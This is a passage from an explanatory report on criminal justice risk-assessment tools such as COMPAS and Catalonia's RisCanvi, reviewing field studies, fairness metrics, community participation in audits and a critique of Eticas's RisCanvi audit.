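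Professionals also outperformed lay people in an experiment with RisCanvi, the main risk tool in Catalonia's criminal justice system. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) asked people to estimate whether released prisoners would return to prison within two years. Some participants then saw the prediction of a machine-learning version of RisCanvi and could revise their answers. The participants were members of the public recruited online and a separate group of students and professionals in data science, criminology and social work, some of whom used RisCanvi at work.

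Participants in every group moved their estimates towards the algorithm's and became slightly more accurate. However, the only statistically significant advantage was that of the students and professionals over the public. Accuracy also depended on whether participants saw a risk as a probability or as a rank among other prisoners, which matters for COMPAS because its deciles are ranks. In follow-up discussions, professionals rejected full automation but considered the tool useful for training and checking difficult cases.

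Participants' answers in this experiment didn't decide whether anyone went to jail, so it measures how people predict, not how they weigh a prediction against other aims. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe another experiment, in which lay participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In a third, advice made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm alone. Stevenson and Doleac cite an experiment with practising judges and invented cases, in which risk scores led to harsher treatment of poorer defendants relative to richer ones.

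### Comparing the field studies

The field studies mostly agree, although they cover different decisions and have different weaknesses.

| Place and decision | Main comparison | Effect on decisions | Effect on racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broward County, sentencing | Before and after COMPAS | Less confinement for both races | Wider |
| Kentucky, bail | Before and after a new law | More release at first, then a partial reversal | Wider |
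| Virginia, sentencing | Eligible and ineligible defendants, before and after | No overall change in incarceration | No clear change statewide; wider in the most responsive courts |
| Dane County, bail | Random choice of cases | No significant change in error rates | No significant difference by race |

The stronger designs found smaller effects. Detention fell most clearly in the two places where the evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons, and in Kentucky much of the reduction soon disappeared. A review of 22 earlier studies found the same pattern. When the studies were combined, the odds of incarceration with a risk tool were 0.63 times the odds without one. That would lower an incarceration rate of 40 per cent to about 30 per cent, a difference that would affect many people, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reduction small. The estimate is doubtful mainly because more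 than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

No score clearly narrowed the racial gap in any of the four places. A separate review of 21 articles found little evidence that risk tools made racial disparities worse, but few of those studies were of high quality. The results from Dane County and from Virginia statewide are consistent with no effect or a modest effect in either direction. The best evidence of harm comes from Kentucky and from Virginia's most responsive courts, and in both cases part of the harm came from how judges responded to the scores.

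### Judges without scores

A biased score might still be an improvement if judges are more biased without it. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimated that two-thirds of the gap between Black and white release rates in New York City came from unequal treatment of people who would have behaved alike if released. Their measure of bias is close to ProPublica's, so the same objection about base rates applies. It would be inconsistent to call COMPAS biased by this measure and ignore similar gaps in judges' decisions.

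Judges also make mistakes that a formula would not. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and other researchers compared bail judges with a machine-learning model. They found that judges released many high-risk people whose current charge was minor and were too strict with low-risk people facing serious charges. In their simulation, following the model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. It could also have reduced racial disparities at the same time.

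Those are large gains, but they depend on the model making the decisions. Under *Loomis*, a score can't determine a sentence in Wisconsin, so a court there could not simply impose the model's choices. A different formula might do worse than judges. In 2025 the Dane County researchers used their data to compare judges' decisions with what the PSA alone would have recommended. Following the PSA alone would have led to more mistakes about reoffending and to cash bail for more people who did not need it.

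Removing scores would therefore not remove racial bias from bail or sentencing, and critics of COMPAS can't assume that judges would be fairer without it. Defenders who point to judges' failings still need to show that giving judges a score leads to better decisions, and the field studies provide little evidence that it does. Many reformers quoted by The Intercept instead propose releasing most people before trial and requiring a full hearing, with evidence and a defence lawyer who has had time to prepare, before a judge can detain anyone else. None of the field studies compared using a score with that policy.

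## The case for involving affected communities

In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* (2018), 119 organisations jointly opposed pretrial risk scores. Their main demand, too, was the release of most people before trial. They added that where courts kept the scores, affected communities should help design and oversee them. These communities are people who have been arrested, scored or imprisoned, their families, and the neighbourhoods where arrests, scoring and imprisonment are concentrated.

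There are three main arguments for giving affected communities a role in audits. First, they know things about court data that analysts don't. Second, choosing between fairness measures is a value judgement, which vendors and statisticians have no special right to make. Third, auditors with nothing at stake may stop once they have calculated the numbers. The first argument is a reason to ask communities for advice, but giving them power over a decision needs a further reason, which the second argument tries to supply.

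### The 2018 statement

The signatories also wanted courts to stop using money bail. At a detention hearing, prosecutors would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant was likely to flee or was a danger to a specific person.

The statement set conditions for places that kept risk scores. A tool could recommend release or a hearing, but never detention. The public could inspect its inputs and weights, and independent data scientists would test it at least once a year. A funded community board would include survivors of violence, people affected by mass imprisonment, racial justice groups, public defenders, judges and district attorneys. Together with elected officials, the board could suspend a tool that was not reducing detention or racial disparities.

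Reuben Jones, who worked on the statement, had spent 15 years in prison. In the *Implications Tutorial*, he and two other contributors to the statement, Sassaman and Robinson, explain that it opposed the tools but also proposed rules to reduce harm where the tools remain in use. They admit that they had not worked out how a community could validate a tool in practice, because the governance structures are "hard to build and hard to explain".

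The statement itself shows one difficulty. It lists district attorneys among the people who should help design a tool, but excludes groups with a stake in more detention from choosing one, and many people would count district attorneys among those groups.

Advocates for defendants disagreed about whether to oppose the scores. In 2017, the National Association for Public Defense's *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* argued that the existing bail system already treated Black and Hispanic defendants unfairly, and that concern about biased scores was no reason to reject them. But Brooklyn Defender Services and the Defender Association of Philadelphia signed the coalition's 2018 statement. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), which supported the development of pretrial tools, replied that it shared many of the coalition's goals but still considered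 the tools valuable. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had once supported risk scores, called for abolishing them.

### What people with records know

Ngozi Okidegbe, a law professor at Boston University, has written several of the main articles on community involvement in risk assessment. In *Discredited Data* (2022), Okidegbe argues that pretrial tools produce biased results partly because developers build them entirely from police, pretrial agency and court records. Okidegbe's proposed remedy is to use knowledge from the communities that those agencies deal with most. COMPAS is a partial exception because some of its items come from defendants' own answers, although Northpointe chose the questions.

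People who have been through the criminal justice system can explain what a record leaves out. Someone with three arrests knows whether the arrests followed three crimes or three searches on the same street corner. Glenn Rodríguez found a mistake on his own COMPAS form that the parole board had not corrected. Affected people also know about harms that no one records. In *When They Hear Us*, a 2020 speech, Okidegbe noted that existing tools do not account for what detention does to a defendant's family and neighbourhood, and proposed that a tool should count being the main carer of a young child as a reason for release.

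A score would be harder to test if the tool combined risk and harm in a single number. An auditor can compare a predicted arrest with what happened later, but can't do the same with a number that is low partly because the defendant has a child. Okidegbe's proposal treats harm as a separate component, which would avoid the problem if courts also reported it separately.

There is some evidence that first-hand knowledge of the justice system leads to discoveries. In *Aggregation at the Bottom*, Saifee describes men in a New York state prison who noticed that they kept meeting people from the same few places. They collected data on where prisoners had lived and found that 75 per cent of the state's prison population came from seven neighbourhoods in New York City. In Louisiana, a prisoner who helped others with their cases noticed how many of them had been convicted by a jury vote of 10–2 or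 11–1. The state's courts rejected challenges to these split verdicts, repeatedly noting the lack of data on their present effects. Journalists then gathered jury votes from trial records and found that Black defendants were 30 per cent more likely than white defendants to be convicted by a split jury. Louisiana voters later changed the law to require unanimous verdicts.

In both cases, prisoners noticed a pattern and systematic data confirmed it. Nobody used lived experience to replace statistical testing, so the objection that it can't do so doesn't apply here. But Saifee chose these cases as illustrations, and hunches that turn out to be wrong rarely become well known. In Pruss's Pennsylvania study, for example, a consultant from a prison reform group feared one harm, but the interviews pointed to others.

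A randomised trial in Chicago is stronger evidence. It tested a programme of jobs and cognitive behavioural therapy for men at high risk of involvement in gun violence. An algorithm identified some of the men from police data, and outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods referred others. The trial randomly assigned more than 2,400 men to the programme or a control group and followed them for 20 months. Among the men referred by outreach workers, the programme reduced arrests for shootings and homicides by 79 per cent. It also reduced the number who were victims of such violence by 43 per cent, a result that does not depend on whom police arrest.

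Saifee concludes that the outreach workers had noticed things missing from the algorithm's data. This is plausible, but the trial measured who benefited from help, not who was most dangerous. The workers may have been good at choosing men who were ready to change, which would be useful to a support programme but wouldn't show that they could predict rearrest better than COMPAS.

### The Justice Department's forecasting contest

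A US government contest illustrates what can happen when analysts know little about the people in their data. In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, offered $723,000 in prizes for predicting which people on parole would be arrested again within three years. It gave contestants data on 25,835 people released from prison in Georgia, including their drug tests, jobs, changes of address and parole violations. Jegede, Gerchick and colleagues found no sign that anyone had consulted these people or told them about the contest (*Challenge Accepted?*, 2023).

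Some of the winners knew very little about the subject. A team of engineers won $6,000 with an approach based on the belief that "the convict has the choice to come back to jail". Another team won the same amount after spending most of its time developing a software library. Seven of the 26 winning papers questioned whether the results were reliable or useful.

Jegede and colleagues, who work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its New York affiliate, argue that involving affected communities would have dramatically changed the contest or prevented it. People on parole could have told the engineers that an arrest doesn't always result from a person's own choices, and how much a recorded violation depends on the parole officer. But a public defender or a criminologist, whom Jegede and colleagues also want involved, could have explained much of this too.

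Other faults needed technical skill to find. At least two winning teams reported signs that the data contained information from after the date of the prediction, which would make a model look more accurate than it could be in practice. The fairness prize was also easy to exploit. The organisers calculated an entry's fairness by subtracting the gap between the false positive rates for Black and white people from 1, then multiplying the result by a measure of accuracy based on squared error.

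Suppose a forecasting contest counts anyone with a predicted chance of arrest above 50 per cent as a predicted reoffender. If a contestant's model estimates someone's chance at 60 per cent, the contestant can enter 49 per cent instead. If 60 per cent was right, this raises the expected squared error by only 0.11², or about 0.012, and the person can no longer be a false positive. A contestant who did this for everyone above the cutoff would have no false positives in either group and a perfect fairness score, but the model would be no fairer and would predict that nobody would be arrested. A statistician is more likely to spot this loophole than someone who has been on parole.

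### What non-experts need to do an audit

Affected people can learn to help with technical questions, but they need support. The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) reports on workshops in which 17 people without AI expertise audited two tools. They were patient representatives, teachers and parents who might use the tools or be affected by them. One tool predicts which patients in Scotland will need hospital treatment in the next year. The other analyses children's speech to help psychologists understand the children's bonds with their carers.

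Participants easily identified possible problems, including some the developers did not seem to have considered. They found it much harder to decide how to measure a problem, but made progress when the researchers gave them step-by-step prompts and examples. They wanted to record benefits as well as harms, and disliked having to pass or fail each aspect of a tool.

These workshops were small and covered health and education, so they are weak evidence about how people would audit a criminal risk score. Participants in a COMPAS audit would also have to learn what a false positive rate is and why it can conflict with calibration. Still, the difficulty with measurement is likely to be at least as great in such an audit. An audit team of former defendants and statisticians would be more likely to find both kinds of fault in the Georgia contest than either group alone.

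Participants may also need to be paid. Jegede and colleagues argue that officials should treat participation as work. They point out that contestants received prizes, but see no sign that people in the data received anything. Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory AI & Social Justice*, warn that participation is often brief and can hide unpaid labour. Some researchers avoid payment because it can pressure poor people to revisit painful experiences. That concern is reasonable for a single survey, but a board that meets for years without pay will mostly attract people who don't need to be paid for their time.

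### Who should choose the fairness measure

The democratic argument does not depend on what affected people know. A statistician can estimate how much equalizing false positive rates would increase violent crime, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues did, but statistical training does not help anyone decide whether equal rates are worth the increase. The 2018 statement therefore calls for community input on the choice of measure, with advice from independent data scientists.

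The organisers of the Georgia contest made this choice themselves. They rewarded equal false positive rates, which are half of ProPublica's standard, and ignored Northpointe's standard. They may have chosen well, but the people on parole apparently had no say. *The Democratizing Potential Of Algorithms?* (Okidegbe, 2022) describes this as normal for pretrial tools, which courts often adopt without input from the racially marginalised communities that the tools affect most.

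Affected communities don't gain a special right to choose a fairness measure just because vendors lack one. An elected legislature represents them along with everyone else who has an interest in safety or pays for jails. Okidegbe answers that elections represent these communities badly, because imprisonment deprives many of their members of the vote, income and other resources people need to influence politics. This is a good reason to give them more of a say than they have now, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone.

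In the 2020 speech, Okidegbe proposed commissions to write the formula for every algorithm used in the criminal justice system. Technical experts would share power with people who had direct experience of the system, such as former prisoners and crime victims. These community members would control the part of the formula that counts the harm of detention.

Including victims matters because affected communities disagree about crime as well as punishment. A mother whose son is in jail awaiting trial may want fewer false positives, while her neighbour whose son was shot may want fewer false negatives, and many people have reason to want both. No group can settle this disagreement by claiming to speak for everyone. The Leadership Conference's *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns* described the signatories of the 2018 statement as representing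 millions of people affected by mass imprisonment. The signatories include the National Council for Incarcerated and Formerly Incarcerated Women and Girls, but also national organisations with much broader aims, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. A signature is evidence of an organisation's own position, which those millions of people may not all share.

The statement also decides much of the question in advance. It says that a tool should always give far more weight to avoiding false positives than false negatives, and that officials should withdraw a tool if it doesn't reduce detention. These may be good rules, but a board that has to follow them cannot decide for itself how to weigh the two kinds of error. If survivors of violence on the board wanted a lower cutoff for detention, the other members would, under the democratic argument, have to take that seriously.

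Supporters of community power generally accept that it might not reduce imprisonment. Okidegbe says that it may not change outcomes. Saifee concedes that participation can entrench existing inequities, but replies that the same is true when experts and officials are in charge. That is a fair defence of participation in general, but someone who supports it only to shrink jails should want evidence that it does.

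### When consultation makes a tool harder to stop

An invitation to choose between fairness measures is of little use to someone who wants a court to stop using risk scores. It may even be harmful, because officials can then say that the community helped design the tool. Data & Society's *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* reports Alex Ahmed's warning that participation can weaken opposition by offering people symbolic rather than real power, a practice critics call "participation washing".

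Officials often have little reason to act on what people tell them. According to Route Fifty's *Criminal Justice Algorithms Still Discriminate* (2023), Okidegbe found that even where the public can comment on pretrial tools, the comments rarely change anything. In *To Democratize Algorithms*, Okidegbe argues that the usual remedy of more transparency and public debate is too narrow.

Okidegbe has also become more doubtful that participation can work within the present system. In the speech, Okidegbe wanted the tools now in use eliminated but feared that opposition alone would fail, since abolition seemed politically impossible. If it did, communities that refused to take part would have no influence over the tools courts used on them. According to a footnote in the published speech, Okidegbe's position has since evolved. The 2022 article on democracy concludes that giving communities real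 power over the tools may be incompatible with the goals of the reformers who promote them.

The objection applies most strongly to hearings and advisory panels held after a county has bought a tool. It applies less to a board that can suspend the tool, like the one the 2018 statement proposed, though that board would still need elected officials to cooperate. People who want abolition would have the most reason to take part if the board met before the purchase and could recommend buying nothing.

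Affected communities also need time to make a real choice. A two-hour public hearing, with a few minutes for each speaker, is a poor setting for deciding how many extra detentions are justified to prevent one violent crime. *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) recommends audit software that helps people think through trade-offs individually and in groups.

### Whether auditors stop at the numbers

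The third argument concerns which questions auditors choose to ask. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) examined 526 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences between 2018 and 2021. ProPublica's investigation was among the works these papers cited most. In many of the papers that used it, researchers tried to make predictions of reoffending fairer without asking how the data came about or whether better predictions would harm marginalised groups overall. Birhane and colleagues object that this focus also leaves out questions such as how to help people return to society after prison.

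Birhane and colleagues call for research on tools such as COMPAS to centre the participation of the communities it concerns. As an example of a different approach, they single out an AI auditing toolkit whose developers worked with community organisers and people with experience of marginalisation. This suggests that involving affected people was unusual, but they did not count how often it happened. They read the abstract, introduction and conclusion or discussion of each paper they reviewed, so they could have missed cases described only in the methods.

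Researchers who have no personal stake can still raise concerns that go beyond statistics. Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle, in *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, report that 27 academics from universities including MIT, Harvard and Princeton signed an open statement questioning whether pretrial tools measure the right risks. Bao and colleagues made a similar objection to research on the Broward data. Academic incentives may explain much of the narrowness in the papers that Birhane and colleagues criticise, and including former prisoners on the research team would not by itself change those incentives.

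Money might also lead an auditor to stop early. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) points to earlier audits in other fields, where the audited organisation chose, paid or employed the auditors and could hide the results under confidentiality agreements. This is a strong argument for external audits, in which the auditors are independent of a tool's developer and user. But independent auditors can be university researchers or journalists, not only members of affected communities.

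Affected people have a stronger reason to keep asking questions after a report is published, because they or their relatives may get the next score. That stake may also make them favour a particular answer. The ACLU had signed the 2018 statement against pretrial scores before its researchers criticised the forecasting contest. That doesn't make their criticism wrong, but readers should be able to check it. ProPublica's mistake was discovered because its reporters had published their data, and publishing the data from a community-led audit would be a better safeguard than seeking participants without opinions.

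Auditors may be unable to make officials respond. Jegede and colleagues asked the Justice Department under the Freedom of Information Act how it had used or planned to use the contest results. They were still waiting for an answer when they published a summary of their study. A neighbourhood group would probably find it even harder than the ACLU to get such information. Okidegbe's argument for accountability therefore relies on giving communities a formal role in governing the tools, since officials can ignore people who only write reports.

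### What formerly incarcerated people ask for

People who have been in prison may care more about problems that auditors don't usually study. In *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole*, Savage, Nava and colleagues (2026) surveyed 31 men on parole from California prisons. The men had typically served about 17 years; 22 were Hispanic, five were Black and four were white. One of the researchers had also spent more than 25 years in California prisons. The men, who were unpaid, answered ten open-ended questions by post about how they had prepared for parole and what technology might have helped.

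Many described bias, but they attributed it to the parole board. Some said commissioners saw Hispanic men as former gang members regardless of how the men had changed. Others said education could count against them because commissioners saw articulate prisoners as manipulative, though a man who spoke less well could seem not to have changed.

They mostly wanted help getting through the process, rather than technology to expose this bias. They asked for practice hearings, explanations of the board's terms, lists of employers who hire people with felony convictions, and Spanish translations for their families. Several wanted an app to store their certificates and sort their achievements by the board's criteria. One man did not trust commissioners to be fair and wanted a kind of algorithmic assessment as a check on them. He suggested that if AI judged the evidence to be strong, a commissioner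 who still refused parole should have to "clearly articulate why".

This is a reason to doubt that all affected people want algorithms out of the courts, but the survey is poor evidence of what they think about risk scores. Its questions were mainly about preparing for parole and gave ChatGPT and Gemini as examples of AI, so it is unsurprising that the men thought of helpful apps. They were not asked to choose between equal error rates and calibration. All the respondents were men who had already won parole, and Savage and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting through community organisations may have favoured people with more support.

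Other groups have different concerns. Jegede and colleagues cite a 2018 report based on interviews with more than 100 residents of marginalised communities in several US cities. It warned that people and institutions were using residents' data for their own ends, to tell stories about them and especially to treat them as criminals. Comparing only false positive rates would not address that complaint, because residents could object to the data collection even if the scores were accurate.

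Researchers also have to interpret what people tell them. One man in the parole survey wanted official technology from the state's prisons. Savage and colleagues instead recommend tools for prisoners' families, such as browser plug-ins, that would not need a prison's approval. They fear that prisons might reject tools for prisoners or turn them into another means of control. They may be right, but they chose to put families first themselves and do not report asking the 31 men whether they agreed.

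## Audits and oversight by affected communities

People who have been in prison or before the courts have testified about risk scores, answered auditors' questions and recorded judges' decisions, but they have seldom decided what an audit would measure. In the United States, their influence is easiest to trace in Pennsylvania, where they spoke at public hearings on a sentencing tool. The most detailed audit involving prisoners comes from Catalonia, in north-eastern Spain.

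### Hearings in Pennsylvania

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to create the risk score that judges there later ignored. The commission published several versions for comment and held 19 public hearings, according to The Regulatory Review's *Pennsylvania’s Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform*. It also published its own analyses, so speakers could object to particular parts of the formula.

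The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dozens of speakers at hearing assail Pa. plan to use algorithm* (2018) describes a three-hour hearing at which nobody supported the tool. Speakers included activists, defence lawyers and officials from the district attorney's office. Jondhi Harrell, founder of the advocacy group the Center for Returning Citizens, asked that "the basic humanity of our people not be reduced to a number". That month, the campaign group JustLeadershipUSA published a statement in which Harrell, speaking as a formerly incarcerated leader, predicted that people labelled high risk would get long sentences that destroyed their family ties.

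Reuben Jones and other formerly incarcerated leaders delayed the tool, although Sassaman and colleagues credited them with stopping it. The commission approved a revised version by seven votes to two in September 2019 (Associated Press, *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges*, 2019). The table shows the main changes leading up to the approval.

| Feature | An earlier version | The adopted version |
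|---|---|---|
| Definition of reoffending | A new arrest | A new arrest that led to a conviction |
| County of residence | Raised or lowered the score | Not used |
| What the judge sees | A risk label | A note recommending more information |
| Second assessment by county probation officers | Required for low and high scores | Dropped |

Removing the county mattered because Black Pennsylvanians are concentrated in Philadelphia and Allegheny County, which have many more police than rural areas. The Regulatory Review reports that judges still see a defendant's risk classification, but the ACLU of Pennsylvania reports that they do not. The ACLU's account matches Pruss's finding that judges get the same note for low and high scores.

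The ACLU of Pennsylvania opposed even the final version of the tool but called it "far better" than earlier ones, and gave some of the credit to dozens of affected people who testified at the hearings. Todd Stephens, the commission's vice-chairman, also said the commission had improved the tool in response to public testimony, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019).

It is harder to tell how much of this was due to people who had been in prison, because public defenders, prosecutors and data scientists also objected. According to the list of research in its *Risk Assessment*, the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing had studied the effect of removing age, gender and county as early as 2015, so the idea of dropping county did not come from the 2018 speakers. They may, however, have made the change politically easier.

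Some of the opponents' statistics were also weak. The ACLU of Pennsylvania objected that the high-risk label was right only about half the time, "no better than a coin toss". But if 30 per cent of defendants reoffended, high-risk labels assigned by coin toss would be right 30 per cent of the time, so a label that was right half the time would be better than chance. That would not settle whether the label was informative enough to justify its use in sentencing, a question to which Harrell's testimony was more relevant.

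### Proposals and projects in Philadelphia, Chicago and New York

While the state was developing its sentencing tool, Philadelphia was considering a separate score for pretrial release. Local organisers wanted to stop it or, failing that, to audit it. Sassaman, Jones and Robinson proposed a process they called "community validation" in *Building Community Governance Over Risk Assessment*, a set of slides for data scientists.

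Besides the usual test of whether scores predict arrests and missed court dates, the organisers wanted to check results that communities care about, such as whether jails are getting smaller and "less racist". Affected people would also help decide how a court responds to a high score.

Jones gave an example of bias in how officials ask arriving prisoners about contact with their fathers. An analyst who has only the recorded answers can easily miss this kind of bias. COMPAS also includes questions about parents, so people who have answered them could help an auditor even if they know no statistics.

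The proposal is less convincing as a way to measure a tool's effects. A jail population can shrink for reasons unrelated to the score, so the organisers would need a comparison group like the one Stevenson and Doleac used in Virginia. Communities could choose which outcome to measure, but someone would still have to design that comparison.

Nobody in Philadelphia had tried the organisers' method of validation when Pennsylvania was completing its sentencing tool. Technical.ly reported then that the city had still not adopted a pretrial score after years of talks, and that both the district attorney and the chief public defender opposed using one. The organisers had therefore got much of what they wanted, with help from these two officials.

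In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, affected people volunteered to sit in court and record what judges decided about bond, the conditions for release before trial. Sassaman and colleagues write that community bond funds and people who had experienced money bail or jail led the project, and that the prosecutor's policy of releasing data helped them study how judges applied risk scores.

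Court watchers can record things that ProPublica's file lacks, such as the reasons a judge gives aloud. If they also learn each defendant's score, they can check whether judges treat Black and white defendants with the same score differently, as they did in Kentucky. They can't test the score's accuracy without following defendants for months afterwards. Sassaman and colleagues report no findings from Cook County and no change in how its judges used the scores, so the project is evidence that affected people can run such a study, but not evidence of the study's effects.

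When New York City redesigned its pretrial release tool, a research advisory council oversaw the work. Sassaman and colleagues describe its members as leading researchers in algorithmic fairness and experienced criminal justice practitioners, and mention no seats for people the tool had scored. Organisers cited the council as an example of holding a tool accountable, and a council like this can spot technical faults, but it is oversight by experts.

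The Philadelphia slides also suggested using algorithms to watch police and judges. Researchers from the ACLU and several universities took a similar approach in *Flipping the Script on Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Meyer, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022), using federal sentencing records to predict the risk that the court system poses to a defendant. Their first model identified sentences that were especially long given the legally relevant facts. A second model used facts that should be irrelevant, such as race and the location of the court, to predict who would receive one of these sentences.

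This tool scores the risk that a defendant will receive an especially long sentence, rather than the risk the defendant poses to others. It is not community-led, because the researchers decided which facts should be irrelevant and what counted as especially long. Like COMPAS, it can also be wrong because information is missing. A sentence may look too long only because the records omit something the judge knew.

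### How RisCanvi works

RisCanvi, a risk assessment algorithm, has been used in Catalonia's prisons since 2009. University researchers and prison workers designed it for the Catalan government, and no private company owns it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that staff use it in decisions about parole, temporary leave and transfers between prisons.

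Staff are supposed to interview each prisoner every six months. They first complete a 10-item screening version, and use the full 43-item version if the screening shows a high risk, the prisoner committed a violent offence or staff think it necessary. The program gives a low, medium or high risk rating for each of five outcomes: self-harm, violence in prison, breaking the conditions of a sentence, reoffending of any kind and violent reoffending. About a hundred staff members called validators then decide whether to accept the ratings.

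Of RisCanvi's 43 items, 20 describe things a prisoner can't change, such as age at the start of offending, and 23 describe things that can change, such as education. A psychologist in the prison department told AlgorithmWatch that the cutoffs differ by age, gender and nationality. RisCanvi can therefore classify a Spanish and a foreign prisoner with the same score differently. American developers usually avoid setting different cutoffs by race.

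For years the only public evidence of the tool's accuracy was an official report from 2014. In it, 77 per cent of people who reoffended had a medium or high rating, and 57 per cent of people who did not reoffend had a low rating. AlgorithmWatch misread the first figure as the share of people with medium or high ratings who reoffended, which was actually less than one in five.

The figures are compatible because few people reoffended. They imply a reoffending rate of about 11 per cent. At that rate, 110 of every 1,000 people would reoffend, and 85 of them would have a medium or high rating. About 383 of the 890 people who would not reoffend would also have one of those ratings. Therefore, only 85 of the 468 people with those ratings, or 18 per cent, would reoffend.

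### Eticas's method

Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, set out its approach in Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023). An adversarial audit is one that outsiders carry out without the developer's cooperation. Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, in *Community-led AI Audits*, explain how affected people can take part in each of its nine steps:

1. Choose a system by listening to communities and checking whether auditors can get enough access to it.
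2. Study the context, including people's experience of the system and the harm it might do.
3. Identify everyone involved, from developers and users to people affected indirectly.
4. Find out what data the auditors can legally obtain.
5. Form an alliance with communities and the organisations that work with them.
6. Agree on the research questions, methods and timetable.
7. Collect data, with the consent of the people who provide it.
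8. Analyse the data, with communities leading on matters they know best and auditors explaining the technical parts.
9. Recommend changes that communities can use to put pressure on developers and officials.

Galdon-Clavell and colleagues advise planning from the start for what will follow the audit, such as a lawsuit or a campaign. This is sensible because officials can ignore a report, but an auditor who has already planned a lawsuit may find it harder to publish results that would weaken the case.

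They also rank seven ways of collecting evidence by how directly communities take part. Experiments in which affected people use the system come first, followed by data that people donate, then interviews and observation. Comparing the system's outputs with real outcomes comes next, and communities may supply data for this if official statistics are missing. In the remaining methods, which include reading the source code, communities mostly advise and observe.

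Data donation could be especially useful for auditing a risk score. European data protection law generally lets people request a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. If several hundred prisoners obtained and pooled their scores and questionnaire answers, auditors could look for errors and try to work out the formula. The volunteers might differ from other prisoners, so the results would be a poor guide to average error rates. But the prisoners could check the facts on their own forms, which nobody could do for the people in ProPublica's file.

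### The 2024 audit of RisCanvi

Eticas audited RisCanvi with Irídia, a Catalan organisation that defends prisoners' civil and political rights. Irídia decided whom to approach, built trust with them and conducted the interviews. The interviewees included prisoners, a validator, psychologists and social educators working in prisons, and lawyers and advocates outside them.

Galdon-Clavell and colleagues report that prisoners, the people RisCanvi affected most, were the least aware of it. Many had little or no idea that it existed or what rating it had given them. Prison workers said they did not know how it reached its results and did not feel able to contradict them. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues don't give the number of interviews, so it is unclear how common these views were, but even a few such accounts show a problem that error rates could not reveal.

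The interviews also help to explain why staff rarely change RisCanvi's result. Eticas Foundation's *Automating (In)Justice* reports that they did so in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, and treats this as a sign that people have little say. A Catalan official had given AlgorithmWatch a similar figure. As in the Dane County trial, agreement with the tool is weak evidence on its own that the tool influences staff, but it is more worrying when staff say they don't feel able to disagree.

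In the second, statistical part of the audit, Eticas compared RisCanvi's risk factors with public data on prisoners and reoffending because it had no access to the prisons' internal records. It reported "arbitrary correlations" between the factors and concluded that the tool was neither reliable nor fair. Its further conclusion that RisCanvi did not meet the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act was premature, since the duties for high-risk tools had not yet taken effect.

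### The claim of random outcomes

Eticas's *Guide to Community-Led AI Audits* (2026) repeats the audit's most striking claim, that RisCanvi produced statistically random outcomes for 7,713 prisoners. The number of people is wrong, and the best available data contradict the claim that the outcomes were statistically random. The claim is still likely to become the best-known result of community-led auditing, because the guide is meant to show what such auditing looks like in real cases, according to Eticas Foundation's *Latest News*.

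Anna Desmarais of Euronews writes in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* that the RisCanvi algorithm affected roughly 7,713 people in 2022. The audit's statistical comparison instead used data on 3,600 people released in 2015, which Eticas said was the only public dataset. The auditors therefore could not have measured outcomes for the larger group.

*Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit by Dribia Data Research, used better data, drawn from the prisons' internal records. If RisCanvi's ratings were random, people who reoffended would be no more likely to have a high rating than people who did not, and the AUC would be about 0.5. The table gives Dribia's results for the full version of the tool.

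| Outcome | AUC | Rated high, among people with the outcome | Rated high, among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.80 | 49% | 12% |
| Violence in prison | 0.75 | 56% | 21% |
| Breaking sentence conditions | 0.64 | 44% | 24% |
| Any reoffending | 0.65 | 19% | 6% |
| Violent reoffending | 0.68 | 28% | 10% |

People who reoffended were about three times as likely to have a high rating as people who did not. The AUCs for reoffending are a little lower than those usually reported for COMPAS, but well above chance. RisCanvi's ratings were closest to chance when the screening version was used to predict who would break sentence conditions, with an AUC of 0.57. None of the people who broke their conditions had a high rating.

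The audit's use of 2015 data doesn't justify the claim either. RisCanvi may have worked differently then, and Antonio Andrés Pueyo, one of its designers, told Desmarais that it had changed substantially since. But the 2014 report had already found that 77 per cent of people who reoffended had medium or high ratings, compared with 43 per cent of those who did not, so the ratings were often wrong but not random.

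The Eticas Foundation had misread figures about RisCanvi before. In an earlier post, it wrote that 42.7 per cent of prisoners with a medium or high risk of violence did not reoffend. That figure seems to be the false positive rate from the official report. About 82 per cent of medium and high ratings were wrong, so the mistake made RisCanvi look better than it was. ProPublica had confused the same two measures in its reply to Northpointe.

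The post was right that judging RisCanvi's fairness would require a much larger sample. Eticas told Computer Weekly that audits of this kind raise concerns without having all the information. The evidence from 2015 was enough to raise concerns, but not to support a claim about thousands of prisoners seven years later.

### Responses to the audit

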